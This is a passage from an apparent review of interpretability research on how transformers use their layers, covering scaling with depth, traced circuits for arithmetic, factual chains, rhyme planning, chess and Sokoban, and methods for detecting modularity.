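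Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer turns the residual stream, using about two million tokens of web text. In a 24-layer Pythia model, the first and last layers turned it by close to 90 degrees, while nearly all the middle layers turned it by about 26 degrees. This even pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The middle layers barely changed the other 0.4%, and those that Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents. Across models of different depths, the average turn in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. The results were similar in Qwen 2.5 and, with some differences, in Meta's older OPT models.

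They take this as evidence against compositional assembly for most tokens and most layers. But the angle measures only how far the vector turned, not what the layer computed. A layer could retrieve a fact that a later layer needs while turning the vector no more than neighbouring layers do.

The direction of each layer's change helps to distinguish between the two remaining possibilities, a smooth path and averaging. On a smooth path, one layer's change should point in nearly the same direction as the next layer's. In the language models, the changes made by neighbouring layers pointed in largely unrelated directions, which fits averaging better.

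### Why averaging makes loss proportional to one over depth

Suppose each layer estimates the same output value and typically misses it by 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the average of n estimates typically misses by 2/√n. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error.

| Layers | Typical error of the average | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
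| 16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The squared error is 4/n, so doubling the number of layers halves it. A residual network adds its layers' outputs, so the sum is an average if each layer contributes 1/n of its estimate. The argument depends on the errors being independent, because more layers wouldn't help if they all made the same mistake.

If the n layers instead follow a smooth path, each takes a straight step along 1/n of it, and the path's curvature causes an error proportional to 1/n² in each step. If these errors are independent, their total is roughly proportional to √n/n², or 1/n^1.5. The loss is proportional to the square of this total, or 1/n³, so doubling the depth would cut the loss to an eighth.

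To see which of these matches real models, Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to 203 results from the Chinchilla experiments, in which Google DeepMind had trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of data. The formula is

loss = A/widthᵃ + B/depthᵇ + C/dataᶜ + E

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The depth exponent b came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the 1 that averaging predicts and six standard errors below 3. When they left out the first and last layers, which don't seem to take part in the averaging, it was 1.1 ± 0.2. The fitted formula was off by only 0.4% on average.

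The formula can fit well without separating depth from width correctly. Depth and width mostly grow together in the Chinchilla models, and the width exponent was also close to 1, so the two terms have similar shapes. Liu and colleagues got similar exponents when they resampled the data, but resampling tests the stability of the fit, not the choice of formula.

They also ran a *teacher-student* test, in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a larger one that the researchers designed. The teachers had 128 layers and the students 6 to 48. Some teachers used the same weights in every layer, which moves the vector along a smooth path. Others had independent random weights in each layer, so the vector followed an irregular path that the students couldn't imitate in fewer, larger steps. With these teachers, the students' depth exponent was close to 1 in every setting. The students'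 layers also turned the vector by even amounts and in unrelated directions, as in the language models.

With smooth teachers, the exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3 at the end, but it stayed near 1 when the teacher put almost all its probability on a few outputs, because the students learned too slowly to finish. Real text often has one very likely next word, so an exponent near 1 could also come from smooth refinement that training hasn't completed. Liu and colleagues consider this unlikely for the part of the loss that depends only on depth, but they can't rule out other mechanisms. Their test had no teacher designed for compositional assembly, and the case against it is based on the language models' internal states.

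### Averaging inside a chain

Averaging and composition can occur in the same model. Liu and colleagues allow that layers may form groups, where the layers in each group share one job and the groups do different jobs in order. If a task needs four steps, a 24-layer model could use six layers for each step and a 48-layer model could use twelve. The deeper model would do each step more accurately but would not be able to do more steps.

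Pythia 12B completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In one experiment, researchers scrambled the tower's name at the input and then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring states in either of two groups of layers brought the answer back. The earlier group seems to collect information about the tower, and the later group seems to select the city. Within each group, the effect varied irregularly from layer to layer, which suggests that several layers perform each function together.

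This would explain how a model can contain a real serial circuit and still perform nearly as well after losing a layer. It also means that the effective depth that matters for reasoning, the number of sequential steps, could be much smaller than any of the counts in Hu and colleagues' table.

### Family trees, one answer token at a time

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that earlier tests were too coarse to detect models using more depth on harder problems. They tested models on short stories about families, such as one in which Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth. The story ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the next word should be "daughter". Each story links 2 to 10 relations, which gives an exact measure of difficulty, and the answer is always a single token.

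Csordás et al. and Hu et al. averaged their measures over all the tokens of longer answers, which could hide a real effect. If one token in twenty needed 10 extra layers and the rest needed none, the average would rise by only half a layer. Their measures also track how much a layer changes the residual stream or later computations. Curth et al. used one-token answers, so they could instead find the layer at which the correct answer first becomes readable through the logit lens.

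In most of the smaller pretrained models, answers to easy and hard stories started to emerge at the same layer. In the largest ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and the 14B model Phi-4-reasoning, correct answers to short stories emerged several layers earlier than answers to long ones. This fits a chain of steps, because a longer story would need more of them. It also fits averaging, because a model with weaker evidence for the right word would need to add up more estimates before that word ranked first.

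Curth and colleagues therefore also used activation patching to follow one relation through the network. They changed a word such as "brother" to "father", which changes the answer, and then copied single states from the original run into the new one. If copying the state at the changed word restores the original answer, the information hasn't yet moved on from that word. If copying the state at the end of the story restores it, the information has already arrived there.

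In longer stories, the information left the changed word at an earlier layer, so the models spread the work of combining relations over more layers. On average, the information also reached the end of the story at an earlier layer, though a longer chain of relations should finish at a later one. This early arrival didn't recur in stories with a greater variety of relations. The evidence for adaptive depth in pretrained models is therefore limited, as Curth and colleagues acknowledge.

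Training GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task gave clearer evidence. Some models kept their original weights and learned only small additions to their attention layers, a method called LoRA. In the others, training could change every weight. Both groups learned the task, and for longer stories they started combining relations in earlier layers and finished in later ones. In the fully trained models, longer stories also made the correct answer readable only at later layers, and more of the network took part.

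The fully trained models lost their general language ability, and their accuracy fell on stories with 11 to 15 relations, which were longer than any in training. The LoRA models kept their language ability and their accuracy on the longer stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses its full depth on the training stories has no layers left for longer ones. On this view, a general language model doesn't devote more layers to hard problems partly because it needs those layers for other tasks.

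### Deeper models still score better

Extra layers may still help. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models on a public leaderboard and found that deeper ones generally score higher, even after controlling for width and model family. Their analysis left out the amount of training data, so it's unclear how much of the advantage comes from depth itself. Averaging also predicts an advantage for deeper models, because each added layer lowers the loss a little, though by less than the one before.

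A narrower model with more layers can still be worse than a wider one of the same size. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) report that at about 7 billion parameters, a 64-layer model had a loss of 2.417, while a wider 32-layer model had a loss of 2.298. This evidence is weak because they trained each model only once and give two different parameter counts for the deeper one.

### Normalization and the curse of depth

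One explanation for the weak late layers is architectural. Nearly all current language models use *pre-layer normalization*, which gives each layer a copy of the residual stream rescaled to a standard size. The stream itself is not rescaled and keeps growing.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates how fast the residual stream grows. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the squared lengths add up, so the stream has length √L after L layers. After 4 layers its length is 2, and adding a vector of length 1 at a right angle turns it by 27 degrees. After 64 layers its length is 8, and adding such a vector turns it by only 7 degrees.

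As the stream grows, each layer also depends less on any one earlier layer. In the same example, the 65th layer reads a rescaled stream in which each earlier contribution has only one-eighth of the total length, so removing one changes the input very little. A model can compensate by writing larger vectors in its later layers, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages this.

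In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that pre-layer normalization causes the small contribution of late layers, which they call the *curse of depth*. They removed one layer at a time from Llama 2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek models and found that removing any one of most of the later layers barely affected scores on a broad exam. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalizes the stream after each addition, the late layers mattered most. They then trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalization and found the same contrast, which is good evidence that normalization affects which layers matter most.

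Their mathematical argument is less conclusive. It shows that very deep layers pass their input along almost unchanged if the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth. But their bounds allow any growth rate from linear to exponential, and the conclusion doesn't follow if growth is linear.

Going back to the older design isn't an easy fix, because Sun and colleagues' larger models failed to train with it. They instead multiply the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l. After 20 billion tokens of training, a model with 7 billion parameters had a loss of 2.50 with this change, compared with 2.69 without it. In a model with 130 million parameters, the change also meant that removing late layers hurt performance more.

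Later experiments have not consistently supported this remedy. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens and found that the scaling did not improve loss and slightly lowered the depth score. Their much longer training may partly explain why their results differ from those of Sun and colleagues. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares normalization methods in models of up to 512 layers. With Sun and colleagues' scaling, results got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-layer normalization kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512.

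Neither width nor the task of predicting the next word explains the curse of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models of the same width but different depths and found that layers in the deeper ones were more redundant and less useful. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) studied seven families of protein models, some of which predict the next amino acid, while others fill in hidden ones or remove noise from a whole sequence. In nearly all of them, skipping late layers had little effect on the rest of the computation, and in most families this pattern was stronger in larger models. The main exception was ESM3, whose weakest layers were mostly near the input.

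### Growing a model from four layers

Kapl and colleagues tested whether architecture alone determines how a model uses its layers. They compared two 24-layer models that both used pre-layer normalization and differed only in how they were trained. They trained one at full depth from the start. The other started with four layers, and after training it for a while, they copied four layers from its middle, inserted the copies there and continued training. They did this five times to reach 24 layers.

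They compared two versions of this method, MIDAS and their own LIDAS, which copy slightly different layers when the number of blocks is even. All the models reached about the same loss on new text, but the grown models did better on reasoning tests and needed 22% less computation to train.

| Model (1.7 billion parameters) | Loss | Math word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth from the start | 1.96 | 13.75% | 34.84% |
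| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07% | 40.88% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59% | 47.34% |

The grown models also used their later layers more. On a variable-tracking task, the ordinary model had almost reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to layer 24. The grown models also had higher depth scores, and skipping their late layers hurt performance more.

Training therefore affects how a model uses its depth even when the architecture is fixed. Solutions that use late layers heavily and solutions that don't can predict text equally well, so the loss alone does little to favor the deeper ones. Which solution a model reaches seems to depend on the path training takes. When a model starts with four layers, training has to make all of them useful, and each new layer starts as a copy of one that already works. This fits the greedy account of training.

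It is less clear whether the grown models run longer chains. Kapl and colleagues could swap neighbouring blocks of four layers in the middle with fairly little loss of accuracy. This could mean that the blocks don't depend on one another, or that they form a chain of identical steps. If three blocks each add 1 to a number, swapping two of them doesn't change the output, although each uses the result of the one before. Reversing the order of four consecutive layers did much more damage, especially across the boundary between two blocks, so the order of individual layers matters. They describe the grown models as a relaxed form of looped transformer, with blocks that do similar work but don't share the same weights.

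### Repeating the same layers

Looped models run the same layers several times. Kohli and colleagues' models used about two layers for each fact in a chain, so repeated layers can support serial computation when the training data require it.

Csordás and colleagues looked for the same effect on a wider range of arithmetic. They trained ordinary transformers and MoEUT, a design that shares weights between layers, from scratch on math questions. In these models, unlike in pretrained Llama, later steps of a calculation used later layers, and the effect was stronger in MoEUT. Extra training on arithmetic hardly changed how a pretrained Llama model used its depth. These observations come from inspecting four examples by hand, so they are suggestive at best.

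The content of the training data also seems to affect how a model uses its layers. A language model normally learns to predict every token, including unpredictable ones such as the numbers in a question. When Csordás and colleagues removed the questions from the loss and trained only on the answers, both the ordinary transformer and MoEUT used more of their layers to process the answer. On one set of problems longer than those in training, accuracy rose from 41% to 48% for the transformer and from 36% to 63% for MoEUT. A model trained on general text has to use some of its layers to predict such tokens, which may be one reason it uses so little extra depth on hard problems.

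## Circuits and multi-step reasoning found inside trained models

Measuring a whole layer can show that it matters, but not what it computes. To find out, researchers pick a narrow task, work out which parts of a trained model produce the answer, and test their explanation by changing those parts. They have found both sets of parallel rules and chains of dependent steps, sometimes in the same model and even for the same prompt.

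### Subtraction with a bag of heuristics

People usually learn to subtract serially, working column by column and borrowing where necessary. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer language model, answers prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

The arithmetic circuit was first found by activation patching, which replaced the model's internal states on one problem with its states from an unrelated problem such as "21 + 17 =". Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied a number or the operator to the last position in the prompt. The MLPs in the upper half of the model then produced the answer there. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to get the arithmetic right.

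Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Then 158 gets three points, and every other number up to 1,000 gets at most two. The three neurons can work at the same time because none depends on another's result.

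Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a *bag of heuristics*. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule applies to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less. The model kept much of its accuracy partly because other rules still supported the right answer, as one would expect of parallel circuits.

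They also followed another model, Pythia 6.9B, through training. It already relied on such rules at 23,000 steps, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, and its final set of rules formed gradually until training ended at 143,000 steps. They found no sign of an earlier algorithm that the rules replaced. This is roughly what the greedy argument predicts, since each rule by itself makes the right answer a little more likely.

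The circuit isn't entirely parallel, because some rules build on others. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers instead of raising the score of an answer. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the result may depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Llama 3 8B receives 226 as a single token, so it doesn't get the separate digits that the column method needs.

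### Two paths to 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a *replacement model* that imitates the MLPs with 30 million features. Few features are active at any time, and many correspond to one recognizable concept. For each prompt, the researchers drew an *attribution graph* showing how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked the graph by suppressing or adding features in Claude itself.

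On the prompt "36+59=", the graph contains two main paths.

| Stage | Rough-size path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Look up the pair | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

One path estimates the rough size of the sum, the other finds that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate is enough to pick the right one if it is off by less than 5. Here the estimate is 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. Neither path carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens, because the estimate already accounts for it.

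The two paths run in parallel, but each is a short chain of steps. Together they work well for two-digit numbers. For five-digit numbers, a model with only these two paths would still need an estimate within 5 of the true sum, so it would probably need more paths or written steps.

The model also uses parts of this circuit elsewhere. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is active when the model predicts the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

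A sum can also be a step in a longer calculation. When the model computes (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it toward answering 9. But other features respond to the form of the expression and help feed the 9 into the multiplication, so the model answers 27. Training can therefore build a serial chain out of small parallel pieces, so the two are not always competing solutions.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

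Completing the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires two facts, one after the other. In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for naming a capital, and the model answers "Austin".

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is strong evidence for a two-step chain like the one small transformers learn when trained on artificial facts.

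The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas. A model could learn such a link simply because the two cities often appear together in text. The California experiment shows that the chain can override the direct path. It doesn't show how much each normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. When they replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly.

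Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths for almost every prompt they examined. When a prompt asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan promote "basketball", while the word "sport" separately promotes the names of sports in general. These paths cooperate, but others compete, such as those for complying with a harmful request and for refusing it.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

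Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it" by ending the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, even though a model that writes one word at a time could leave the rhyme until the last word.

These features influenced the rest of the line as well as its last word. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the earlier words to lead up to "habit". They then activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In the couplet, changing the features had an effect only at the line break.

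The model plans rhymes serially. The sound of the first line leads to candidate words, and a candidate then shapes the wording of the second line. Later tokens can use the plan because attention copies information to them from the line break, though only into higher layers. Features for planned words appeared in about half of the poems examined. In the others, the model may not plan, or the replacement model may lack the necessary features.

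### Look-ahead that late layers override

Leela Chess Zero's network provides similar evidence outside language. Jenner and colleagues ran patching experiments on it and also trained a simple probe to identify the landing square of the move after next. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues also found what may be a mechanism for working out the consequences of a move. In 78 of the network's 360 attention heads, attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the later move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from its landing square. This cut the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.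 They tested only one line of play per position, but Cruz later found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves.

Even a working look-ahead circuit may not determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues investigated why, in some positions, a winning move ranks first in a middle layer of Leela but not in its final output. They found that late layers give increasing weight to safe moves, whereas many of the winning moves that lost first place were sacrifices. In 63% of these positions, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention layer, so the last MLP displaced it.

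Researchers tested this explanation by shifting the network's internal state at layer 13 so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then chose the winning move in 71.7% of the positions where it had previously rejected that move. On 10,000 general puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

The training objective doesn't reward the override. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a separate search program, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the positions where the network had rejected the winning move, it put 93% of its weight on that move. But such positions are probably very rare in training, so a general preference for safe moves would have raised the network's training loss only a little.

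### Plans on a Sokoban board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Several studies examine networks that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what each move does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that such a network forms internal plans and that altering a plan changes what it does.

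A trained network can plan many moves ahead. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict a network's actions about 50 steps in advance from its internal state. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in circles. This may give it time to plan, because it runs nine layers in sequence for each move and carries its memory forward, so each extra move allows another nine layers of work on the plan.

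In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one value for every square of the board. In some channels, a high value means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction. The network starts paths at the boxes and the targets, then lengthens them one square at a time. A path of 20 squares needs about 20 extensions if it grows from one end, but only about 10 if it grows from both. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative value travels back along it and erases its last few steps, so an alternative can replace it.

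Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network depends on these plans by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier moves. Erasing the 59 channels that hold paths cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The second group was smaller, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. They also used their account of the network to extend it to a larger board. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a level on a 40 × 40 board after they multiplied by 1.4 the weights that lengthen paths.

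The network can extend many paths across the board in parallel, but it has to extend each path serially because each extension depends on the one before. The network's design favours this method because it applies the same layers repeatedly, as a looped transformer does.

### Questions answered without written steps

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work and covers few prompts. A quicker test is to ask a multi-step question and require an answer without written reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* found that models that couldn't combine two artificial facts could sometimes combine an artificial fact with a natural one. Tests that use only artificial facts therefore underestimate what models can do with facts they learned in pretraining.

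A model can sometimes answer a multi-step question about real-world facts without reasoning through the steps. Consider the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Games, but a model could connect her name with the United States without knowing either fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in training.

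In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt avoids such shortcuts by linking unrelated facts through numbers. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Always giving the most common answer scores less than 5% on these questions.

| Model | Released | Two facts in sequence | Three facts in sequence |
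|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 60% | 34% |

Accuracy on questions that require combining two facts rose about sixfold in 32 months. On questions that require three, almost all of the improvement came in the last six months of that period. A company's newer models didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, did worse than the older Opus 4. Much stronger models have come out since, so current ones may do considerably better.

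Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt supplied the beginning of its response and counted an answer as wrong if the model returned any reasoning with it. Greenblatt estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the model's scores.

Scores fall as the chain of facts gets longer. If Gemini combines two facts 60% of the time, and adding a third is as hard as adding the second, it should combine three 36% of the time, close to the measured 34%. It should then combine four about 22% of the time, but every model scored at or near chance on four. One possible reason is that an intermediate result appears so late in the network that too few layers remain to use it.

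*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* describes a simpler case of this problem. In a story, Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemma 2 9B represents "bank" as a riverbank only in its deeper layers, so the early layers can't use that meaning when they process later words. When asked whether Fred will find a cash machine there, the model can revert to the more common meaning of "bank".

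A shortage of layers can't be the whole explanation. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed, and repeated the question and tables in the prompt, the model followed chains of two and three facts perfectly and chains of four more than 75% of the time, so it has enough layers for four lookups in the prompt. As with small transformers, facts stored in the weights seem harder to chain than lookups in the prompt.

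Serial steps also reduce accuracy much more than parallel ones. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning, and proposed two test questions. To answer the easier one, a model must add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. To answer the harder one, a model must name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini got this right 80% of the time, while Opus 4.5 was wrong every time.

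On a larger set of such questions, Gemini scored 89.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when they only had to look up two numbers and add them. When they also had to name the element with that atomic number, their scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%. A model can look up the two numbers in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can name the element.

Models were also better at adding several facts than at following a chain of the same number of facts, although Greenblatt had expected a larger gap. When Gemini added six facts, its answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, even though the median total was 288. A path like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to estimate the rough size of a sum could explain this, but nobody has traced the circuit behind these answers.

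Greenblatt also tested the effect of adding filler after the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300. This raised Gemini's accuracy from 46% to 60% on questions that required two facts and from 18% to 34% on those that required three. The figures in the table include this improvement. An earlier post by Greenblatt reports that filler also improves answers to mathematics problems. The numbers are fixed in advance, so they can't record intermediate results as written reasoning does, and like any longer prompt they add almost no serial depth. Evidently, extra parallel computation can make a short chain of reasoning more reliable.

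### What a traced circuit leaves out

Published circuits are mostly the ones researchers could understand. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their best examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Nikankin and colleagues found their circuit and tested its rules on problems the model answered correctly, and Jenner and colleagues kept about one chess puzzle in 40. The Sokoban studies used a type of network that already behaved as if it planned. These studies show that the mechanisms exist, but they can't show how common they are.

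The tracing method can also make a computation look shallower than it is. Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they leave out any step that works by changing where a head attends. Lindsey and colleagues think an important link in the model's circuit for opposites, such as "small" and "large", works this way. Features in the replacement model can also write directly to any later layer, which makes connections that skip layers more prominent. Some of the many short paths in these graphs may therefore come from the method.

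A circuit can account for nearly all of a model's performance even if researchers don't fully understand it. The usual measure is *faithfulness*:

faithfulness = (C − A) / (M − A)

Here M is the whole model's score for the right answer, C is the score with only the circuit working normally, and A is the score after replacing every component's activity with its average. If M is 1 and A is 0.2, a circuit with a score of 0.968 has a faithfulness of 0.96, the average that Nikankin and colleagues report for arithmetic. This means that little outside the circuit matters for these prompts, but the rules they identified may not fully explain what happens inside it. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, contrary to their suspicion that the model makes mistakes when too few rules apply. However, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less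 total support when the model got it wrong.

Faithfulness doesn't distinguish a chain from a set of parallel circuits either, and removing one path at a time can be misleading when a model has both. Suppose the chain through Texas and the direct path from Dallas each add 3 points to the score for "Austin". If the model needs only 2 points to give that answer, removing either path leaves the answer unchanged, and both seem irrelevant. If it needs 5, removing either path causes a mistake, and each seems fully responsible. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to remove each path separately and then both together.

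## Whether trained networks split into modules, and training that makes them

A traced circuit shows which components a network uses for one narrow task. Those components form a module only if they do little else. Otherwise, removing them would damage other abilities too. To show that a network splits into modules, researchers need a measure of how separate its parts are. Each measure they have tried can fail in a different way.

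### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. The neurons are the nodes, and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a link. They divided the neurons into groups with weak links between them and scored the division with the *normalized cut*:

n-cut = Σ cut(g) / vol(g)

Here cut(g) is the total strength of the links that leave group g, and vol(g) is the total strength of the links attached to its neurons, with links inside the group counted twice because both ends are in it. Suppose the links inside each of two groups have a total strength of 9, and the links between the groups have a total strength of 2. The score is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If the same overall strength were spread evenly, with 5 inside each group and 10 between them, the score would be 1.

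A few very large weights could produce a low score by chance, so Filan and colleagues also scored copies of each network with the weights in each layer shuffled. Trained networks often had lower scores than their shuffled copies, so training had arranged the weights into groups.

But a strong link matters only if the network uses it. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study links that are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour. These links arise because a transformer's parts communicate through a residual stream that is too narrow to give each part its own direction. Turner and colleagues recall that many links in Claude 3.5 Haiku joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A clustering method that counted such links could merge two parts that never interact.

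Another problem is that normalized cut can depend on how the weights are scaled. If you multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network gives exactly the same outputs, but its normalized cut can change.

### One mask for each sum

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules by function instead. They froze a trained network and learned a *mask*, which switches each weight on or off, for one subtask at a time. They trained each mask to preserve performance on its subtask with as few weights as possible. An on-off choice has no gradient, so they learned a probability for each weight and sampled masks from those probabilities.

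They said a network *specializes* if it uses different weights for different functions, and *reuses* weights if it uses the same ones whenever it needs the same function. A well-written program does both, with one routine for addition that it calls wherever it needs a sum, and another for multiplication.

In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply two numbers, depending on a signal in the input. The masks for the two operations kept largely different weights, so the network had specialized. In another, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. The masks for the two sums also had little in common, so the network had learned addition separately for each pair, even though one adder would have been enough for both.

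Low overlap between masks is therefore desirable in the first experiment but undesirable in the second. The overlap also has to be compared with chance. If each mask keeps 1,000 of 10,000 weights, two unrelated masks will share about 100, while with perfect reuse they would share all 1,000. The failure to reuse weights resembles the two-hop problem described earlier, in which a transformer needs one copy of a fact in its lower layers and another in its upper layers.

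The method's main weakness is that learning a mask is itself a form of training. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020) found a subnetwork of an untrained image network that classified photographs as well as a smaller trained network. A mask that works therefore shows that some subset of the weights can perform the task, but the full network may perform it another way.

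### Removing one half of a rule

One test is to remove the subnetwork and see what the rest of the network can still do. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained image models to find the odd one out of four pictures. The other three followed a rule with two parts, such as one shape being inside another and the two touching. The researchers learned a mask to select the weights that compute one part of the rule, such as "inside", and then deleted those weights from the full model.

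If a model has a module for "inside", removing that module should leave it unable to detect "inside" but still able to detect contact. If it instead matches each picture to a stored template of the whole rule, removing the part it uses for "inside" should eliminate both abilities. Lepori and colleagues often found the first result, in vision models and in language models that had learned two-part rules of grammar. The pattern varied between models and tasks, and pretraining made it more consistent in the language models.

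This is better evidence of modules than a mask alone. But the test can still miss a second copy of the same ability, and it requires a researcher to guess the subtasks in advance. A network may well divide "inside and touching" in a way nobody thought to test.

### Splitting the weights without naming the subtasks

*Parameter decomposition* tries to infer a network's division into parts from the network itself. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write a network's weights as a sum of components. Each component should be simple, and each input should need as few of them as possible.

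Take the two neurons mentioned near the start, which hold a + b and a − b. Their incoming weights form a small matrix, which is the sum of two simpler ones:

| | Original weights on a and b | Component for a | Component for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Second neuron | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |

Each component affects both neurons, so a search for modules among the neurons would miss the components. But the component for b can be deleted without any effect whenever b is zero, and the method looks for this kind of regularity.

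The original version was expensive and hard to tune. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made it more practical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split each weight matrix into pieces that read a single direction and write a single direction, as both components in the table do. For each input, a small extra network estimates the importance g of every piece, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

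m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and penalizes any change in the output. A piece with an importance of 1 stays at full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength, so it can keep that score only if its strength doesn't matter.

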